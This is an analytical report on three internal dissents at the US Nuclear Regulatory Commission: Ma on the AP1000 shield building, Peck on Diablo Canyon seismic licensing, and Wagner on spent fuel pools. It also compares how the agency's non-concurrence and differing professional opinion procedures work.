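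Vecchio partly supported him. He wrote in an email that large commercial packages rarely give good results for difficult problems in reinforced concrete, but added that no definitive study had shown this and that his evidence was anecdotal. The staff noted that Westinghouse did not use the one program he had specifically criticized. The programs it did use were common in the nuclear industry, and Westinghouse had compared their predictions with its own tests.

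The staff acknowledged in its defense, however, that Westinghouse's modeling approach did not capture brittle out-of-plane shear failure, the type of failure that Ma feared. Westinghouse instead set a limit on how far the tie bars could stretch, based on the point where brittle failure had begun in the tests, and stopped the analysis when a tie bar reached it. This workaround is reasonable if the model predicts the stretching accurately, but the model could not simulate a brittle failure on its own, and the result depended on choosing the right limit.

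Bergman concluded that the margin was large enough to cover a lot of uncertainty. He saw no basis for rejecting the analysis without specific evidence of a material error. This put the burden on Ma to find one. Ma thought the burden should be on Westinghouse, because it was proposing a new type of structure and its own test had gone badly.

### Ma's rebuttal

In his rebuttal, Ma relied heavily on the doubts of other reviewers. He quoted questions from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British nuclear regulator, which was assessing the same design. The inspectors had noticed that the tie bars held the plates in place against the pressure of wet concrete during construction, resisted out-of-plane shear, helped to transfer force between the plates and the concrete, and kept the concrete from splitting. They asked why Westinghouse had treated these loads separately when they could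 act at the same time. They also pointed out that the load dropped sharply after the module failed in tests, but not in the computer model.

These were only questions, and they may have had good answers. A review by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the NRC had hired, was more damaging. Brookhaven examined an analysis that Westinghouse had done with a program called LS-DYNA, and had "no confidence" that the company had applied an appropriate level of quality assurance. Some of the results looked obviously wrong to the reviewers. Some stresses around the air inlets were less than a fifth of those in the standard analysis, and Westinghouse had not explained why.

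Brookhaven's review dates from May 2010, though, and Westinghouse sent the NRC more information in June, August and September. By October the staff considered their main concerns about the models resolved. The review is good evidence that the analysis had serious quality problems in the spring, but weaker evidence about the version the staff finally accepted.

Ma also reported that the NRC's reviewer for tornado missiles had said his review covered only concrete structures, not the steel-concrete wall. If so, one of the staff's reassurances was incomplete. Bergman repeated in his answer that tornado loads were well within the wall's capacity but did not address the reviewer's statement.

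Another consultant's report came too late for the staff response. Thomas Hsu, a University of Houston engineering professor consulting for the NRC, wrote it with Y. L. Mo in November 2010, and it appears in the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002*. Unlike Vecchio in July, Hsu and Mo knew about the pushover analysis. They accepted that the out-of-plane stress it predicted was very small, but they still wanted the NRC to enforce the ductility ratio of 3. In their view, the requirement existed to protect against loads the designers had not thought of, so a calculation based on expected loads could not replace it.

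They illustrated this with a factory roof in Miami that had collapsed on a stormy night, which Hsu investigated in the 1970s. The manufacturer had left out the steel that normally reinforces concrete beams against shear, because its tests showed that the beams could carry the predicted load without it. The beams rested freely on their supports in those tests, but in the factory workers had welded the ends to the columns, which put the beams under tension. Wind could also lift the roof and make it vibrate.

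The example illustrates Ma's concern well, but it doesn't show that the shield building had the same problem. The Miami beams had no shear reinforcement, while Module 2 had tie bars and two thick steel plates. Hsu and Mo also argued that a pushover analysis was unsuitable for such a tall and irregular building. This criticism applied to only part of Westinghouse's case, since the company had also carried out dynamic earthquake analyses.

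### "More robust" but not required

Bergman decided that Ma's concerns required no change to the design or to the evaluation's conclusions. The staff would only clarify some of their explanations, including the one about the pushover analysis. Since these edits did not address Ma's concerns, Bergman saw no need to ask him to concur again. The final status on the form is "The non-concurrence remains in place."

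Bergman accepted that the changes Ma wanted "would result in a more robust structure" but rejected them because they were "not necessary to meet regulatory requirements". A dissenter can be right that a change would make a plant safer and still lose, because the NRC decides whether a design meets its rules, not whether the design could be safer.

There are good reasons for this. Almost any structure would be stronger with more steel in it, so a regulator needs some point at which it stops asking for more. If reviewers could demand every improvement they thought of, companies would not know what approval required, and different reviewers might hold similar designs to different standards.

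The distinction works best when the rule is precise. If a rule requires a wall to withstand a certain load, staff can calculate whether it does, and anything beyond that is optional. But the main rules in this case were general. One of them, General Design Criterion 1, requires quality standards "commensurate with the importance of the safety functions to be performed". Someone has to judge what that means for a new type of wall with a huge water tank on top.

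Ma argued that Module 2 violated this criterion because the AP1000's shield building had more safety functions than others but would meet a lower standard. The staff replied that they applied the same review criteria regardless of the tank. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that ties the standard to the importance of the building's functions. Their stronger argument was that the calculated strains were small and the margins large, so the design was good enough even for an important building.

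Bergman's distinction justified rejecting Ma's proposal only if the staff were right that the existing design met the rules, which was the point in dispute. Simply writing "not required" would have given Ma no real answer, but the staff defended their conclusion at length, and an outside reader can follow most of their reasoning.

Bergman also wrote that Ma and others had improved the safety of the original design, and he listed the tie bars, thicker plates, better connections and redesigned roof. "Unfortunately," he wrote, "we were unable to achieve a consensus that the design has improved enough." Ma therefore influenced the building considerably, but mostly through ordinary review work before he filed the form.

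### From the dissent to certification

The dispute next reached the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Ma was among the staff who presented to its AP1000 subcommittee on 17 November 2010, according to the NRC's transcript, *ACRS AP1000 Subcommittee* (2010). The subcommittee closed the meeting to the public for most of that day to protect Westinghouse's information.

The full committee agreed with Ma on one point, that the areas with widely spaced tie bars could fail in a non-ductile way under the high loads of an aircraft impact. It noted this in letters of December 2010 and January 2011, which the NRC later excerpted. It therefore wanted evidence that the computer model used for aircraft impacts described such failures properly. Westinghouse compared the model with a test on a beam with widely spaced tie bars. The committee found good agreement and concluded that the aircraft assessment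 complied with the NRC's rule.

The NRC published the proposed certification rule on 24 February 2011. On 7 March, Representative Edward Markey wrote to the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, asking him not to approve the design until the agency had dealt with the safety concerns. Most of his questions were about the shield building. Four days later, the earthquake and tsunami in Japan led to the Fukushima accident, which drew much more attention to Ma's dissent.

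In *Congressman Raised Concerns About Seismic Resiliency of Westinghouse AP1000 Design*, Ed Markey's office attributed to Ma a warning that the reactor's containment could shatter "like a glass cup". Ma had written about the wall of the shield building, which is a separate structure from the steel containment vessel. Markey's office also stated that the shield building had failed physical tests, but one of its two main types of module had failed one kind of test.

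In May 2011 the NRC announced new problems with Westinghouse's calculations. Jaczko said the company's computations for the shield building appeared to be wrong (Wald, 2011, *Regulators Find Design Flaws New Reactors*). For example, Westinghouse had not considered a range of possible temperatures when it calculated earthquake stresses. Jaczko wanted the company to correct the work and explain why it had submitted flawed information. There were also questions about the peak pressure inside the containment in an accident. Westinghouse told World Nuclear News that none of the issues was significant for safety and that it had found several of them itself.

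These errors support Ma's and Brookhaven's general doubts about the quality of the analysis, but they do not prove that Ma was right. The temperature range was not one of the main objections in his dissent, and correcting it would not show whether Module 2 needed to be ductile. Neither Jaczko nor the NRC staff said that the new questions had changed the agency's view of Ma's objections.

The agency formally replied to Markey on 15 August. The NRC (2011) also treated the issues in his letter as public comments on the proposed rule, alongside more than 13,500 other submissions, most of which favored some kind of delay. The Commission approved the amended design, which still included Module 2, in December 2011.

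### A second attempt

In June 2011, while the certification was still pending, Ma emailed his managers that an aircraft might destroy the shield building by punching through the brittle wall, or by hitting the water tank and bringing the roof down onto the containment vessel. In July 2012, after certification, he filed a differing professional opinion (DPO). He called the certified building unsafe and asked for a thicker, more ductile wall and a new connection between the roof and the tank.

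The NRC had aimed to decide the case by November 2012 but took until February 2015. A review panel that included a member Ma had proposed found against him on aircraft impacts, and the director of the Office of New Reactors agreed. Westinghouse, the NRC's research office and the panel's consultant had each analyzed an impact and found that the aircraft would not break through the wall. The panel attributed this mainly to the wall's curvature. A curved wall carries part of the load as compression along its length, like an arch, so it can resist an impact that would perforate a thicker flat wall.

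Ma appealed, and the group that reviewed his appeal also questioned how relevant the failed test was to an aircraft impact. The test had measured shear across a beam, which is different from an object punching through a wall, and neither steel plate had torn by the end. These findings are fairly strong evidence against the idea that an aircraft would shatter the building like glass. They are less relevant to Ma's broader argument that a building should be ductile in case an earthquake affects it in a way nobody has modeled.

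The second attempt did lead to an inspection, which the office director ordered on the panel's recommendation. It covered Westinghouse's analysis of the roof tank and of debris that might fall on the containment vessel. NRC inspectors carried it out between July 2015 and February 2016. They agreed with Westinghouse that the tank's inner wall would hold and that, even if a large piece of debris fell, it would not breach the vessel.

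## Diablo Canyon, 2012 to 2014, and how a differing professional opinion differs

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant with two reactors on the California coast. Resident inspectors work at the plant they oversee. In early 2012 Peck refused to concur on an inspection report because he thought the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had not shown that its safety equipment would work after an earthquake on any of three nearby faults. His managers changed one word in the sentence he objected to and issued the report. In July 2013 he took the dispute further by filing a differing professional opinion (DPO). The NRC rejected it in May 2014 and his appeal that September.

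Like John Ma, Peck used both formal procedures and lost both times. But Ma thought a wall might break, while Peck mainly argued that the NRC was not enforcing the plant's license.

### Three earthquakes in one license

Diablo Canyon's licensing documents cover three earthquakes. Engineers measure the strongest ground shaking in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The last column of the table shows the highest acceleration that engineers calculated for the plant's replacement steam generators (Peck, 2015, *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*).

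| Earthquake | Peak ground acceleration | What it represents | Calculated peak at the steam generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design Earthquake | 0.2 g | The strongest shaking reasonably expected during the plant's life | 6.9 g |
| Double Design Earthquake | 0.4 g | The strongest shaking from active faults within 75 miles, except the Hosgri fault | 8.0 g |
| Hosgri Event | 0.75 g | A magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the Hosgri fault | 5.0 g |

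In PG&E's calculations, the Hosgri Event shakes the ground more than the two smaller earthquakes do but shakes the steam generators less, because PG&E used different methods for the three earthquakes. For the Hosgri Event, it assumed more damping, meaning that vibrations die out faster, and reduced the shaking applied to the buildings by about 20%. The methods for the two smaller earthquakes were more conservative, so they produced larger numbers.

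Oil company geoscientists discovered the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore while Diablo Canyon was under construction. PG&E argued that the fault was not active enough to count under the NRC's rules, but the NRC wanted the company to consider it. As a compromise, PG&E analyzed the fault separately, and the NRC accepted less strict methods for that analysis.

### Three more faults

In November 2008 PG&E told the NRC about a possible new fault about a mile from the plant, later called the Shoreline fault. In January 2011 the company reported that the Shoreline, San Luis Bay and Los Osos faults could each shake the ground about 70% more than the Double Design Earthquake's 0.4 g. That is roughly 0.68 g, still below the 0.75 g of the Hosgri Event.

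The plant's license requires certain safety equipment to be "operable", meaning able to do its job under the conditions in the safety analysis. If it isn't, the company has a limited time to fix it before it must shut the reactors down. When new information raises doubt about whether the equipment is operable, the company must promptly evaluate whether the plant can keep running while it works on a permanent solution.

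PG&E at first refused to do this evaluation, arguing that an earlier study, the Long Term Seismic Program, already covered the new faults. The NRC had required that study as a condition of the original license, but the study's results never became part of the plant's licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments that the plant must meet. In June 2011 PG&E did the evaluation and concluded that everything was operable, because the new ground motions were smaller than those of the Hosgri Event. In October it asked the NRC to amend the license so that the Hosgri analysis would serve as the plant's safe shutdown earthquake.

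The choice of method shows how PG&E and Peck could start from the same faults and reach opposite conclusions. If the calculated acceleration rises in proportion to the ground motion, an earthquake of 0.68 g would produce about 13.6 g at the steam generators by the Double Design method, well above the 8.0 g in the existing analysis. By the Hosgri method, it would produce about 4.5 g, which is below the existing 5.0 g. These figures are only illustrative, because real calculations also depend on the frequencies of the shaking.

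### One word in an inspection report

The case, NCP-2012-001, fell under the 2006 draft rules. Representative Lois Capps asked for its record at a hearing in December 2013. Macfarlane (2014), then the NRC's chairman, sent her the completed form with explanatory notes.

Peck, the senior inspector at the site, objected to a draft NRC inspection report that covered PG&E's evaluation. The draft stated that "the inspectors" had found an initial basis for reasonable assurance that the equipment would withstand the new ground motion, but Peck disagreed with that finding.

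He gave two main reasons. PG&E had not shown that the vessels and pipes holding the reactor's cooling water would stay within American Society of Mechanical Engineers code limits if the Double Design calculation used the new ground motion. It also had not shown that other equipment would work, such as the fans that cool the containment building after an accident. The Double Design analysis predicted stronger shaking at the fans than the Hosgri analysis did, so passing the Hosgri comparison was weak evidence that they would work.

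Peck proposed that the NRC cite PG&E for violating its own procedure for evaluating operability. He did not claim that the plant was about to fail. He noted that inoperable equipment is not necessarily unsafe, but said that a finding of inoperability would force the NRC to get involved before the reactors could run beyond the license's time limits.

In Section B, his supervisor praised the research and did not dispute the facts. "While this concern has overtones of safety, the actual questions are procedural," the supervisor wrote. The supervisor also accepted that PG&E would eventually need to do a full operability evaluation, but thought the existing licensing basis provided no way to deal with new earthquake data.

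Management's answer relied on a meeting on 30 January 2012 between the regional office and staff from the reactor and research offices at headquarters. They agreed that a ground motion and the method for analyzing it should be used together because both rest on the same assumptions, so putting the new ground motion into the older calculations would give a number with no technical justification. PG&E could therefore use the Hosgri comparison as an initial check, and the license amendment would settle how to do the full evaluation. The participants also agreed that the plant was operating safely.

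Managers therefore rejected the violation Peck wanted. They replaced "the inspectors concluded" with "the staff concluded", so the report no longer attributed to him a view he did not hold. The report would also cite PG&E for failing to perform an operability evaluation between June and October 2011, a different and narrower violation. Peck continued to non-concur.

The one-word change corrected an inaccuracy, but it also made the report less informative, because someone reading only that sentence would not learn that the inspector closest to the plant disagreed.

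### Was the plant safe, or in compliance?

Neil O'Keefe, the branch chief who signed the report, later added 33 notes to the text of Peck's dissent because he thought the original record had not fully explained the issues. A weakness in the agency's first answer was that Section C, at about two pages, didn't address many of Peck's specific claims.

The case in the notes is stronger. O'Keefe pointed out that a larger ground motion shakes every part of the plant more. The Double Design figures were higher only because that method assumed less damping, so Peck's comparison of the two sets of curves was misleading. O'Keefe also argued that PG&E lacked a clear requirement to compare the new ground motion against, not information about how strong its equipment was.

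This is a good reason to doubt that the reactors were in danger, but it doesn't fully answer Peck. He argued that PG&E had to meet the conditions in its license, including the conservative ones. According to the plant's safety report, the Double Design analysis covered all active faults within 75 miles except the Hosgri. The three faults fit that description, so on a plain reading they belonged in the analysis. If the method was too conservative for modern data, PG&E could ask for a license amendment, and the NRC would review the new method and give the public a chance to request a hearing.

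A recent precedent was PG&E's replacement of the reactor heads. Some components in the initial design exceeded the code's stress limits in the Design and Double Design cases, though not in the Hosgri case. According to Peck, PG&E had to obtain license amendments in 2010 to use less conservative damping values. If new damping values for a reactor head required an amendment, it is hard to see why PG&E could apply the whole Hosgri method to new faults without one. One possible answer is that an operability evaluation is temporary, and the NRC's guidance allows alternative methods in the meantime.

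However, according to a passage Peck quoted from that guidance, companies should compare an alternative method with the licensed one to make sure the alternative does not overstate how well equipment will perform. For the same ground motion, the Hosgri method always predicts less stress than the Double Design method. O'Keefe thought the guidance did not support Peck's stricter reading, but he did not explain in his notes how the Hosgri method would pass this comparison.

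If Peck was right, the NRC might have had to shut down two reactors because of a calculation that its staff considered very conservative, even though PG&E had already analyzed the plant for a larger earthquake. The staff were understandably reluctant to accept his position, but they could have dealt with the problem by approving a new method or formally exempting the plant. Peck's later DPO allowed for both options.

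### The amendment that PG&E withdrew

In answering the non-concurrence, management relied on the license amendment to settle the question that the inspection report left open, but the amendment never settled it.

By June 2012 NRC staff were discussing a proposal that PG&E withdraw its request. Sebrosky (2013) writes in *quick discussion related to withdrawal of Diablo Canyon seismic license amendment request* that one meeting was meant to get approval for a withdrawal "based solely on" a letter of March 2012. In that letter the NRC had asked for new studies of earthquake hazards after the Fukushima accident, so reviewing the old request first may have seemed wasteful.

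Peck explained the withdrawal differently. He wrote that the NRC's technical reviewers had concluded that the Hosgri method did not meet the agency's criteria for a safe shutdown earthquake, and that the agency let PG&E withdraw the request instead of rejecting it. The two accounts could both be true, because the meeting notice describes the proposed grounds for withdrawal, and there may have been other reasons.

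In October 2012 the NRC told PG&E to add the Shoreline fault to the plant's safety report as a lesser case of the Hosgri Event. Peck thought this indirectly gave PG&E much of what it had sought in the amendment. The agency had earlier said that it needed to clarify the license, but now it treated the matter as largely settled. Peck's non-concurrence could not have covered this, since he had filed it months earlier against a different document.

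### The differing professional opinion

Peck filed his DPO on 19 July 2013, and the NRC numbered it DPO-2013-002. In *Differing Professional Opinion* (2013), he challenged two agency positions:

- **The correction.** The NRC wanted PG&E to add the Shoreline fault to the safety report under the Hosgri evaluation. Peck argued that this needed a license amendment and left out the San Luis Bay and Los Osos faults. He wanted the NRC to take enforcement action so that PG&E would promptly correct its safety analysis.
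- **Operability.** The NRC considered all the required equipment operable. Peck wanted the reactors shut down until PG&E showed that the equipment could perform its safety functions at the higher stresses, or until the NRC approved an exemption or another lawful way to keep them running.

He was therefore asking for much more than in 2012, when he wanted only to have a violation cited in an inspection report. He also worried that if a company could show operability without meeting its own safety analysis, other plants might use the same argument for problems unrelated to earthquakes.

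The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, a collection of internal records that the agency released in 2015, describes how it handled the case. The Differing Views Program manager sent the DPO to Eric Leeds, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, because it challenged positions that his organization had established. Leeds had to set up an independent panel and then decide the case himself.

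Before the panel was complete, Peck objected to one proposed member because he worked in the same division as a seismic specialist. Peck described the specialist as the main contributor to the response to his non-concurrence, and wrote that she had made allegations about him to the Inspector General, who cleared him. Someone else from that division replaced the proposed member, and Peck noted that the potential conflict was the same.

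Peck also tried to keep the panel from treating the case as a question about earthquakes. He wrote in an email that he assumed all the seismic evaluations were correct, and that the DPO was about how the agency enforced license requirements and verified operability. He thought the same issues could arise with flooding or a reactor's emergency cooling.

The panel's final members were Britt Hill, Rudolph Bernhard and Michael Case, the chair. None of them came from Leeds's office or the region that had issued the inspection report. Case worked in the research office, which had sent staff to the January 2012 meeting, although that does not mean he was involved. The panel needed information from PG&E and a peer review of that information, and a government shutdown interrupted its work. Leeds issued his decision on 29 May 2014, 302 days after the agency accepted the case.

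The decision went against Peck. The NRC's *Communications Plan*, an internal document for handling questions about the case, said the agency had concluded that the plant remained within its approved design and licensing basis and that the DPO had revealed no current operability concerns. It added that Peck agreed there was no immediate safety concern.

Peck had never based his case on an imminent danger, so this last point damages it less than it may seem. But it probably made his proposed remedy harder to accept, since managers are unlikely to shut down two reactors over a compliance problem that even the dissenter doesn't think is urgent.

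### The leak and the appeal

Peck appealed on 23 June 2014 to Mark Satorius, the EDO. In August, the Associated Press reported on a leaked copy of the DPO, and the dispute became national news. Satorius upheld Leeds's decision on 9 September.

The agency then hurried to publish the file, with Peck's consent. The program manager expected a lot of public interest on 10 September and thought it was very important that people could read Satorius's decision quickly, according to an email from that day that the NRC later released.

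Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that had campaigned against the plant, accused the agency in *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety at Diablo* (2014) of suppressing the DPO for more than a year and criticized its "closed-door decision". "Suppressing" seems too strong, because the NRC normally limited access to DPOs until it had closed the case, and in January it had given Capps the earlier dissent, which contained much of the same argument. But the group had a point about the effect, since nearly 14 months passed between Peck's filing and the DPO's official publication, and the reactors could run throughout that time on the basis of the position he was challenging.

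### Peck's own account

Peck's comments on the process changed within a few months. In September 2014 he wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014) that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. In January 2015 he told Senator Barbara Boxer that he had exhausted the internal processes and that the NRC had been "more focused on justifying past decisions" than on addressing the specific issues he had raised.

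These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because reviewers can spend months on a dissent and still answer a different question from the one the dissenter asked. Peck had asked whether the NRC was following its own rules, and in his view the agency answered that the plant posed no immediate danger. He conceded in the letter that the people who considered the plant safe "may or may not be correct", but he still wanted a formal license review to establish whether they were.

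An NRC inspection between the two statements may also have influenced him. In September 2014, shortly before the first statement, PG&E published a new seismic study that put the length of the Hosgri fault at 171 kilometers, up from 145 in the 1977 analysis, but predicted less shaking at the plant. Peck attributed the lower prediction to new equations and assumptions. He did not claim they were wrong, but argued that PG&E needed the NRC's approval to use them. In December the inspectors found that all the required equipment was still operable. Peck thought they had again failed to check the new methods against the licensed ones.

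### Where the seismic question stands

Friends of the Earth continued the argument in a petition to suspend operations at the plant. The Commission referred the petition to the staff in 2015, according to an NRC document list. The NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017) records the group's argument that treating the new seismic information as a lesser case of the Hosgri earthquake was not enough to show an adequate safety margin. The staff completed its review in 2017 without suspending operations.

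The dispute later moved to the renewal of the plant's licenses. In its *Petition for Review of Memorandum and Order*, the local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the Commission to overturn an order that had kept the group from raising new issues. The group argued that the Commission had to consider the seismic questions fully before renewing the licenses. These proceedings depend partly on newer data, so their outcome would not necessarily show whether Peck was right about the license as it stood in 2012.

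### The two procedures compared

The DPO program is older than the non-concurrence process. The NRC already had a directive on it in 1999, and revised it in 2004 after an Inspector General audit and a special review, according to an NRC notice. The latest public version of the directive appears to be from July 2023, before the March 2026 changes. The table compares the 2023 rules for DPOs with the 2020 rules for non-concurrences.

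| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it challenges | A draft in the concurrence chain | A position in a signed and dated agency document |
| Who may file | Employees with a role in the document; others need permission | Most employees, and contractors, whether or not they worked on the document |
| Can the dissenter stay unknown? | Hardly, because the form goes to the whole concurrence chain | Not to everyone, but one manager can file for a dissenter and keep the name confidential |
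| Who examines it | A coordinator whom the approver chooses | A panel, normally of three people, including one from the dissenter's list |
| Who decides | The senior executive above the document signer | The head of the office or region that issued the document, or a deputy |
| Appeal | None, but the employee can file a DPO | To the EDO, or to the Commission for offices that report to it; contractors cannot appeal |
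| Effect on the decision | The document normally waits for the answer | The position stays in force |
| Publication | Managers decide, if the dissenter wants release | Managers decide after the case closes; the dissenter can ask them to remove the name |

By June 2014 the NRC listed Peck under the Office of the Chief Human Capital Officer, where he would not normally have had a role in documents about Diablo Canyon. He could still pursue a differing professional opinion from there, but he would probably have needed special permission to file a non-concurrence on a new document about the plant.

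A dissenter can file a DPO confidentially by giving an unsigned copy to a manager or the program manager, who files it and relays messages. NRC (2023) warns that this may not always protect the person's identity. In a small specialty, colleagues might recognize the author from the argument. The agency won't accept a DPO if nobody knows who wrote it, but may handle the concern as an allegation.

The main difference between the two reviews is that a panel examines a differing professional opinion. Its chair must be a senior manager or senior adviser, normally from another office, and can't be the dissenter's immediate or second-level supervisor. As far as possible, the members should not have helped form the contested position. They meet the dissenter, agree on a summary of issues and conduct interviews, and they can bring in outside experts. They may not consider the dissenter's motives or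 qualifications.

The NRC has also changed how it forms panels since Peck's case. In 2013 Leeds was responsible for setting up the panel that would review his own office's position. Under the 2023 rules, the program manager sets up the panel in coordination with the dissenter, the person who will decide the case, and the Director of the Office of Enforcement. This gives the decision-maker less control, although the dissenter still can't veto a member.

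The panel only makes recommendations. The head of the office that issued the document normally still makes the decision and can reject the panel's conclusions. A non-concurrence has a similar weakness, since the approver is the signer's superior. In the DPO process, the panel's written report partly compensates for this weakness, because an office head who overrules three independent colleagues has to explain why in a file that may become public.

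An appeal should focus on technical flaws in the first decision. The EDO can choose how to review it and does not have to appoint another panel. The EDO's decision is final, but the staff must enclose the case file with any related paper that goes to the Commission.

### Why the same dissent can go through twice

The 2023 directive explicitly allows an employee to file a DPO on the same grounds as a completed non-concurrence. The DPO need not repeat the earlier review, because managers handling a non-concurrence are deciding whether to issue a particular document, often with a deadline approaching, and may reasonably leave a larger question for later. A DPO lets the employee raise that question again once the agency has taken a position on it.

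In 2012, Peck's managers could say that the inspection report described only an initial check and that the amendment would settle the rest. By 2013, they could no longer say this. The differing professional opinion also took the dispute from a regional branch chief to the director of the reactor office, and then to the Executive Director for Operations, who had the authority to change the agency's position.

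The second review did not change the outcome for Peck, but it produced a much fuller public record. Ma's DPO, by contrast, at least led to an inspection. A DPO does not suspend the position it challenges, so the disputed position stayed in effect during the review, a drawback for anyone who thought Peck was right. The EDO and the Commission can act at once if a DPO appears to raise an immediate danger, but Peck's did not appear to raise one.

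Since March 2026 the NRC has checked whether it has already addressed an issue before spending more resources on it. The 2023 directive had a similar rule, but it excluded only issues the agency had already considered or turned away under the DPO process, not issues raised in an earlier non-concurrence, and it made an exception for significant new information. Nuclear News did not report whether the new check also excludes issues raised in a non-concurrence. Under such a rule, a screener could have turned Peck away in 2013 because his managers had already answered him, even though the amendment their answer depended on was gone.

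## Spent fuel pools, 2013 to 2014: dissent sent to the Commission

Managers on the NRC staff decided the Ma and Peck cases. When a paper goes to the Commission, the staff only advise, and the Commissioners can read a non-concurrence before they vote. That happened with COMSECY-13-0030, a November 2013 memo in which the staff advised the Commission to stop studying whether plants should move spent fuel out of their cooling pools sooner.

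Brian Wagner, who worked on risk analysis in the NRC's research office, had filed a non-concurrence on the draft. He thought the staff had played down results that favored moving the fuel and had not analyzed cheaper ways to make the pools safer. In May 2014 the Commission accepted the staff's recommendation but told them to explain their position on one of the cheaper options.

### Why the pools are full

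Fuel stays hot after it leaves a reactor, so plants keep it under water, which cools it and blocks its radiation. The designers of US plants expected fuel to stay in the pool only briefly before going to a reprocessing plant. But reprocessing failed in the 1970s and the government never opened a permanent repository, as Macfarlane explained in *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030*. Plants therefore fitted denser racks, which increased the capacity of some pools up to fivefold, according to the National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* (2016). Most plants also use air-cooled containers called dry casks, but they usually move fuel into the casks only when they need space in the pool.

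If a pool lost its water, the zirconium tubes around the newest fuel could catch fire. During the 2011 Fukushima accident, some people said publicly that this was happening there. Inspections later showed the pools had stayed intact, but within a few months of the accident NRC staff had started a new study of the danger.

NRC staff modeled a severe earthquake at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant similar in design to Fukushima. If the pool leaked and operators could not add water, an average release from a full pool would displace about 4.1 million people long-term, compared with about 81,000 if the older fuel had been removed. Removing the older fuel made a release much smaller but no less likely, and the staff estimated the chance of a release at only about 1 in 8 million per year.

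A second analysis extended this work to other pools in the central and eastern United States, leaving western plants such as Diablo Canyon for later. The staff compared two options:

- **Keep the pools full.** Plants already had to arrange their fuel so that each hot bundle, or assembly, had four cooler ones around it to absorb heat. The NRC calls this a "1 x 4" pattern.
- **Move fuel sooner.** Plants would put all fuel older than five years into dry casks by 2019 and keep it out of the pools after that.

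In the first phase of a three-phase plan, before any decision on whether to require the second option, the staff only had to advise the Commission whether the question deserved more detailed study. In COMSECY-13-0030, whose title begins *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue*, they advised that it did not.

### Two tests

The staff first checked the risk against the NRC's safety goals. One goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer for people living nearby. That limit is 1.84 in a million per year, and the staff estimated the risk from a pool accident at 0.015 in a million. They also expected no early deaths from radiation. They would normally have stopped there, but they added a cost-benefit analysis to give the Commission more information.

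The benefit of moving the fuel depends on how often a release would happen and how much harm the move would prevent:

*yearly benefit = releases per year × value of the harm avoided per release*

The staff added up these benefits over the remaining years of a pool's use, discounting future benefits by 7% a year in the main calculation. They called their main set of assumptions the base case. In sensitivity cases, they changed these assumptions and produced a low and a high estimate. The figures below, in millions of 2012 dollars per pool at the 7% discount rate, come from the NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013), which replaced several pages of the analysis.

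| Type of pool | Cost of moving the fuel | Benefit, base case | Benefit, high estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older boiling water reactors, with pools well above ground | 52 | 7 | 73 |
| Other reactors with their own pools | 51 | 6.4 | 77 |
| New reactors (the AP1000) | 17 | 4.6 | 34 |
| Reactors that share a pool | 46 | 7.3 | 120 |

The cost of moving the fuel far exceeds the benefit in every base case but is below it in every high estimate. The dispute was largely about whether the Commission should focus on the base cases or the high estimates.

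### One comparison worked through

The first row covers 31 pools. For each of them, the staff estimated the frequency of a release in the base case by adding three numbers:

- An earthquake of about 0.7 g would happen about 16.5 times in a million years. The staff assumed a 10% chance that it would make the pool leak and an 8% chance that the fuel would then be too hot for air to cool it. That gives about 0.13 releases per million years.
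- An earthquake of about 1.2 g would happen 4.9 times in a million years. The staff assumed that all of these would cause a release.
- Other events, such as dropping a heavy cask, would add about 0.44 releases per million years.

The total is about 5.5 releases per million years, or one every 183,000 years. Nearly 90% of it comes from the stronger earthquake.

The staff measured harm to health in person-rem, the total radiation dose to a population. If 1,000 people each receive 1 rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem. After weighting by the probability of a release, the staff estimated that moving the fuel would avoid 1,740 person-rem per pool among people within 50 miles. At $2,000 per person-rem, this is worth about $3.5 million, or $1.6 million after discounting. Avoided property damage within 50 miles adds $5.4 million. The total benefit is about $7 million, against a cost of $52 million.

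If the staff count people beyond 50 miles, the avoided dose rises to 11,120 person-rem. If they also value each person-rem at $4,000, the health benefit rises from $1.6 million to $20.7 million. Adding the same avoided property damage as before brings the total benefit to about $26 million, or half the cost. At a 3% discount rate, the total is about $39 million, against a cost of $55 million. These totals leave out property damage beyond 50 miles, and including it would narrow the gap further.

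### What Wagner objected to

Wagner's form, NCP-2013-013, is dated 24 September 2013. Thirty-three environmental organizations quoted it at length in *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel From Reactor Storage Pools* (2014), a letter to the Commissioners. Another 2013 case, NCP-2013-010, appears to be unrelated, since the cover sheet of the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-010* lists a different document as its subject and does not mention spent fuel.

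Wagner called the 50-mile limit "arbitrary and technically indefensible". NRC guidance set it for reactors and left the distance for other facilities to be decided case by case. He wrote that the limit could reduce the calculated consequences of a pool accident by nearly a factor of 10. In the corrected figures for shared pools, the avoided dose is indeed 9.4 times as large without the limit. He also knew that the NRC was about to raise the $2,000 value to between $4,000 and $5,000. With the higher value and no 50-mile limit, he wrote, all the base cases were "essentially cost neutral".

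The staff defended their choices in the paper and the analysis, separately from the formal answer on Wagner's form:

| Wagner's objection | The staff's position |
| --- | --- |
| The 50-mile limit and the $2,000 value hide much of the benefit | They reported the alternatives as sensitivity cases, but relied on the base case because it was already conservative |
| The base case does not cover the pools with the highest risk | It was conservative enough for a decision about all plants, and individual plants were unlikely to match the most conservative assumptions |
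| The safety goals suit reactors but not pools | NRC guidance recommended using them, and by that measure the safety benefit was limited even where moving the fuel was worth its cost |
| The staff analyzed only one alternative | Cheaper options were unlikely to improve safety substantially, so the staff followed Commission direction not to analyze them |

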